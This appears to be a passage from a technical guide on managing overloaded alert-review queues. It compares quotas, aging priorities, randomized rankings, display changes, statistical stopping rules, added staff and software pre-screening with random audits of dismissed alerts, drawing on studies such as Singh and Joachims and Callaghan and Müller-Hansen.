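A quota guarantees a share of reviews to one detector, region or type of object. It helps when scores from different sources aren't comparable, for example because nobody has calibrated them. It can also limit the harm from a surge of false alerts. In the example shift, 2,000 extra false alerts cut the number of true alerts reached from 41 to 22. If they all come from one faulty detector and the team caps each detector at 120 reviews per shift, at least 360 reviews remain for the other detectors, and analysts reach about 32 true alerts. On an ordinary day, when no detector comes near the cap, it doesn't change which alerts analysts review.

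A guaranteed minimum reduces the number of true alerts found on ordinary days if the protected source is poor. In the earlier example of a weak ship detector, splitting the reviews evenly found 45 true alerts instead of 60. A minimum loses the fewest true alerts when the last alert read from each source is about equally likely to be true. If 2 percent of ship alerts and 10 percent of launcher alerts are true at their respective cutoffs, each review moved from launchers to ships loses 0.08 true alerts on average. That may still be worthwhile if ships matter more.

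The position of the reserved alerts matters too, because nobody knows exactly how far down the list analysts will get in a shift. Suppose the team reserves 48 of its 480 reviews for ship alerts but puts those alerts at the end of the list. On a day when reviews take 4.5 minutes, analysts stop at position 320 and open none of them. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, describe an earlier design by Zehlike and colleagues that avoids this by requiring a minimum share in every *prefix* of the list, meaning the first 10 items, the first 20 and so on. With one ship alert in every ten, analysts would still open 32 on the slow day.

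Each quota has its own cutoff. Once analysts have opened as many ship alerts as the quota covers, they leave the next one unread, like any other low-ranked alert.

### Priority that rises with waiting time

Many queueing systems prevent starvation by raising an item's priority as it waits. In an alert queue, this works for a temporary backlog but not for a permanent one.

In the live queue described earlier, the team can review 20 alerts an hour, but 16 high- and medium-priority alerts and 20 low-priority ones arrive in that time. Suppose a low alert gets the same priority as a newly arrived higher one after waiting four hours. For the first five hours, the review order is the same as under fixed priorities. After that, some high and medium alerts have to wait behind the oldest low ones. By the tenth hour, high and medium alerts are waiting more than two hours, compared with average waits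 of 4 and 21 minutes under fixed priorities. The team still reviews only 20 alerts an hour, so alerts of every priority are now read late, and the wait for high and medium alerts grows by about 27 minutes with every further hour.

If the overload lasts only an afternoon, raising the priority of alerts as they wait spreads the delay more evenly until the team catches up. This suits alerts that keep their value but does harm when alerts lose it quickly.

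A permanently overloaded team may do better to read low-ranked alerts newest first. Either way, it has four reviews an hour left for them. If it starts with the oldest, every low-ranked alert it opens after ten hours is about eight hours old. Reading the newest first lets it open about a fifth of them soon after they arrive, but it never reads the rest. These results come from queue arithmetic, not a trial in a working center.

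### Randomized rankings

In a fixed ranking, a tiny difference in score can decide whether an alert gets reviewed. Analysts always review the alert at position 480 and never the one at 481, although the two are almost equally likely to be true. Singh and Joachims raised this objection about rankings of job applicants and online sellers, and proposed that a system show different orders at different times so that attention is shared in proportion to merit.

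They define an item's *exposure* as the chance that a reader looks at it, averaged over all the places it might take:

exposure of item i = sum over all positions j of (chance that item i is at position j × examination probability of position j)

An alert that is at position 480 half the time and at 481 the other half has an exposure of 0.5. For two groups of items, A and B, the rule for proportional attention is

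average exposure of A ÷ average merit of A = average exposure of B ÷ average merit of B

where merit is the item's probability of being relevant. To build such a ranking, the system first lists the merit of every item and the examination probability of every position. It then calculates how often each item should appear in each position to serve the reader best while obeying the rule. Next it breaks this table of frequencies down into a set of ordinary rankings, each with a weight. Finally it picks one of those rankings at random, according to the weights, and shows it to the reader.

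In one of Singh and Joachims' examples, three men and three women apply for a job, and the men are slightly more relevant on average (0.80 against 0.77). Ordinary ranking puts the men in the first three places and gives them 1.75 times as much exposure as the women, relative to relevance. Giving both groups equal exposure lowers the usual score for ranking quality by only 0.4 percent. But equal exposure ignores relevance, so the rule would produce the same ranking even if the women's relevance were close to zero. By the same formula, quality would then fall by more than a fifth, a loss that tying exposure to relevance avoids.

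But exact proportions can be a bad target. On a quiet day, analysts could read every alert, yet exact proportions would require them to ignore some of the weaker ones. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) corrects a similar problem by letting weaker items get more than their share of exposure, while still preventing stronger items from getting more than theirs. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) proposes giving items of comparable relevance comparable exposure, partly to stop items from becoming popular only because they were popular before.

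The table compares several rules on the example shift. Its last three columns give the chance that analysts read an alert with a given score.

| Rule for the 480 reviews | True alerts found | Score 0.90 | Score 0.75 | Score 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order | 41 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shuffle positions 381 to 580 | 41 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Reserve 48 places for a random draw | 39 | 100% | 3% | 3% |
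| Attention in proportion to merit | 31 | 42% | 35% | 15% |
| Random order | 24 | 24% | 24% | 24% |

Under full proportionality, the team finds about ten fewer true alerts per shift, a drop of a quarter. Shuffling only the alerts near the cutoff reduces the number found by about 0.2 per shift, because those alerts are so similar, but alerts further down still go unread.

Unlike job applicants, alerts have no claim to fair treatment, and Singh and Joachims see little reason to give strong rights to library books. A security team should therefore judge randomization by what the team learns from it and how much harder it makes the queue to predict. Reserved places provide most of both benefits, with much smaller drawbacks than full proportionality.

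### Changing the display

Analysts may also pay less attention to rank if the screen doesn't emphasize it. Kammerer and Gerjets (2014), in *The Role of Search Result Position and Source Trustworthiness*, compared a list with a three-by-three grid. They asked 80 German students to research two treatments for a disease of the spine, with nine search results and four minutes for each treatment. Half the students saw lists and half saw grids, and within each half, some had the most trustworthy results first and others had them last. The table shows how many of the three most trustworthy results students opened per page, and how many arguments from those sources they could list afterwards.

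| Display | Opened, best first | Opened, best last | Arguments, best first | Arguments, best last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 2.53 | 1.53 | 5.85 | 4.00 |
| Grid | 2.35 | 2.28 | 5.55 | 5.40 |

Reversing the order clearly hurt students' performance with the list but hardly at all with the grid. When the order was good, students with the grid did slightly worse than students with the list. The students didn't know how the grid was ordered, and Kammerer and Gerjets expect the grid's benefit to shrink if people do know. They also think the top rows might regain their advantage in a larger grid.

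Image analysts can compare shapes at a glance, so they could review alerts as small pictures in a grid without adding review time. If each screen showed 25 alerts, the team would still stop partway through the twentieth, so a grid can change how analysts treat the alerts on a screen but not how many screens they reach.

Hiding the confidence score addresses trust bias directly, but it also hides any evidence the detector has that the analyst lacks. A console could ask for a first judgment and then reveal the score, which would add a few seconds per alert. Hiding the score achieves little if analysts can infer it from the order, so the team would also have to shuffle the 480 alerts it expects to read. Shuffling would lose few true alerts: if analysts ran late and reached only 400, they would find about 34 in shuffled order and 35 in ranked order. The main drawback is delay, because an urgent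 alert may now come up at the end of the shift.

Analysts could also work from different orders, such as one by severity and another by confidence. This protects the team if one ranking fails, and comparing what each analyst finds shows which ranking is better. The drawback is the same as for a quota, since analysts using the worse ranking find less. The console has to mark alerts that a colleague has already taken, or two people will open the same one. Each analyst's order should also stay fixed when the page reloads. Singh and Joachims recommend this for search users, so that repeating a query doesn't return a different list.

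A console can also show what remains, for example "1,520 unread, highest score 0.77". This takes almost no effort and doesn't by itself get any alerts read, but it shows the cutoff to the people who decide on staffing. Analysts might also skim alerts to bring the number down. The count doesn't measure how many of the unread alerts are true, which is harder to find out.

### Stopping rules

Lawyers and medical researchers have worked on that problem for years. In a lawsuit, one side may have to hand over all relevant documents from a huge collection. In a *systematic review*, researchers gather every study on a question, such as whether a treatment works. In both cases, software ranks the documents and people read down the list until they think they have found enough. They usually set a target recall. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good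 Time Screening* that a recall of 70 percent or less seems to be enough in legal work, but systematic reviews need much more.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, proposed a rule that works as follows:

1. Choose a target recall and a confidence level, for example 95 percent for both.
2. Read down the ranked list until relevant documents become scarce.
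3. Switch to drawing unread documents at random.
4. Calculate the smallest number of relevant documents that must have been unread at the switch if recall is still below the target. This is (all found so far ÷ target recall) − found before the switch + 1, rounded down.
5. Calculate the chance of drawing as few relevant documents as the reviewers did if that many had been left. Stop when the chance falls below 5 percent.

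In one of their test collections, 45 of 47 relevant documents had been found, and 5,029 documents were still unread. Step 4 gives 45 ÷ 0.95 − 45 + 1, or 3 after rounding down. To rule out three relevant documents among the 5,029, reviewers would have to draw nearly 3,200 without finding any. Ruling out 13 among 3,369 in another collection would take only about 690 draws. The rule therefore requires the most draws when relevant items are rare, as true alerts usually are.

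Across 21 collections, the rule reduced reading by 15 percent on average and missed the target in about 3 percent of runs. A variant that treats documents already read in ranked order as if they were a random sample reduced reading by 17 percent and missed the target less often. The common practice of stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row reduced reading by 41 percent but missed the target in 39 percent of runs.

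Repke and colleagues tested 15 stopping methods on 81 collections, and only Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's never stopped short of its target. (Müller-Hansen is an author of both studies, which the later one discloses.) With a target of 95 percent, however, reviewers using this method read an average of 34 percent of the remaining documents after reaching the target. Stopping after a fixed number of irrelevant documents found only 34 percent of the relevant ones on average.

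A team with a fixed shift can't use such a rule directly, because the rule determines how long people spend reviewing alerts, and their hours are already set. In the example, reaching 95 percent of the true alerts would take about 1,570 reviews, or 78 hours of work, but the team has only 24 hours. Even reaching 70 percent would take 46 hours. Another 2,000 alerts would arrive by the next morning.

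The team can run the same test in reverse, fixing the review time and calculating the recall. With 48 reserved places and two true alerts among them, it could say after one shift, with 95 percent confidence, only that it had found at least 17 percent of the true alerts. After 20 similar shifts, it could say at least 33 percent, not far below the real figure of 39 percent. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* says that researchers who stop for practical reasons should still report the risk that they missed something. But according to *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, 57 of 96 reviews that let software exclude studies gave no stopping criterion.

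Recall may also be the wrong target. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, point out that a patent examiner needs only one earlier document describing the invention to reject an application, however many others exist. Their rule is to keep reading as long as

chance that the next document matters × value of removing the remaining uncertainty > cost of reading it

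For separate alerts, where finding a true one doesn't settle the others, this is much like the earlier rule of reading until the next alert is too unlikely to be true to justify the cost of reading it. Fletcher and Stevenson illustrate this with a cost of £5 per document and a value of £200 per relevant document. With those figures, the example team would need 13 analysts to read every alert worth opening.

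### More staff, or software that reads first

Adding analysts is the only method so far that gets more alerts read without dropping others, but each new analyst finds less than the one before. In the example shift, the fifth analyst reaches about nine more true alerts and the sixteenth fewer than one. A larger team also won't keep up if the detectors produce more alerts to match. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud in instant payments with a team of six analysts. When fraud rose to five times the base rate, a policy designed around the team's capacity produced 1,405 alerts a day, exceeding the limit of 900, and 56 percent expired. The researchers did not test whether a larger team would have kept up.

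Software can also screen alerts first and send analysts only those that seem worth their time. Suppose a program checks the 1,520 alerts that the example team never reaches, and flags 80 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones. It sends analysts 193 alerts, 47 of them true. Analysts make room by dropping the 193 lowest-ranked alerts they used to read, about 15 of which are true. They then reach about 73 true alerts instead of 41.

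That gain depends on the program raising few false alarms. If it flagged 40 percent of the false alerts, only 7.5 percent of the alerts it flagged would be true, the same share as among the alerts analysts were already reading at the cutoff. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) therefore recommends comparing any software investigator with the simplest alternative, such as a threshold on the underlying detector's score.

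Careful reading by software also takes a lot of computation. *FAA Framework* (2025) describes a language-model system that investigates credit card fraud in about seven steps per case. When it also examined images, it used more than 205,000 tokens (fragments of text or image data) per case on average. At that rate, checking 1,520 alerts would take over 300 million tokens per shift.

The program now dismisses alerts that fall below a cutoff in the software. A person can set that cutoff, which makes it better than one that moves with the workload. But in the example, the program wrongly dismisses about 12 true alerts per shift, and closed alerts are less likely than unread ones to get a second look.

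The remedy is again to check a random sample, this time of the alerts the software has dismissed, as Sophos does with AACT. As the software improves, it takes more checks to find each true alert it dismissed. Only about 0.9 percent of the dismissed alerts in the example are true, so 48 random checks per shift would find one roughly every second or third shift. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) works out when such checks justify letting software decide alone. Its guarantee holds only if every case is equally likely to be checked and the error rate changes no faster than a limit set in advance. The checks can't prove that this limit is right, and an attacker who learns what the software dismisses could make the error rate jump within a day. The study also simulated the checks instead of using real analysts' decisions.
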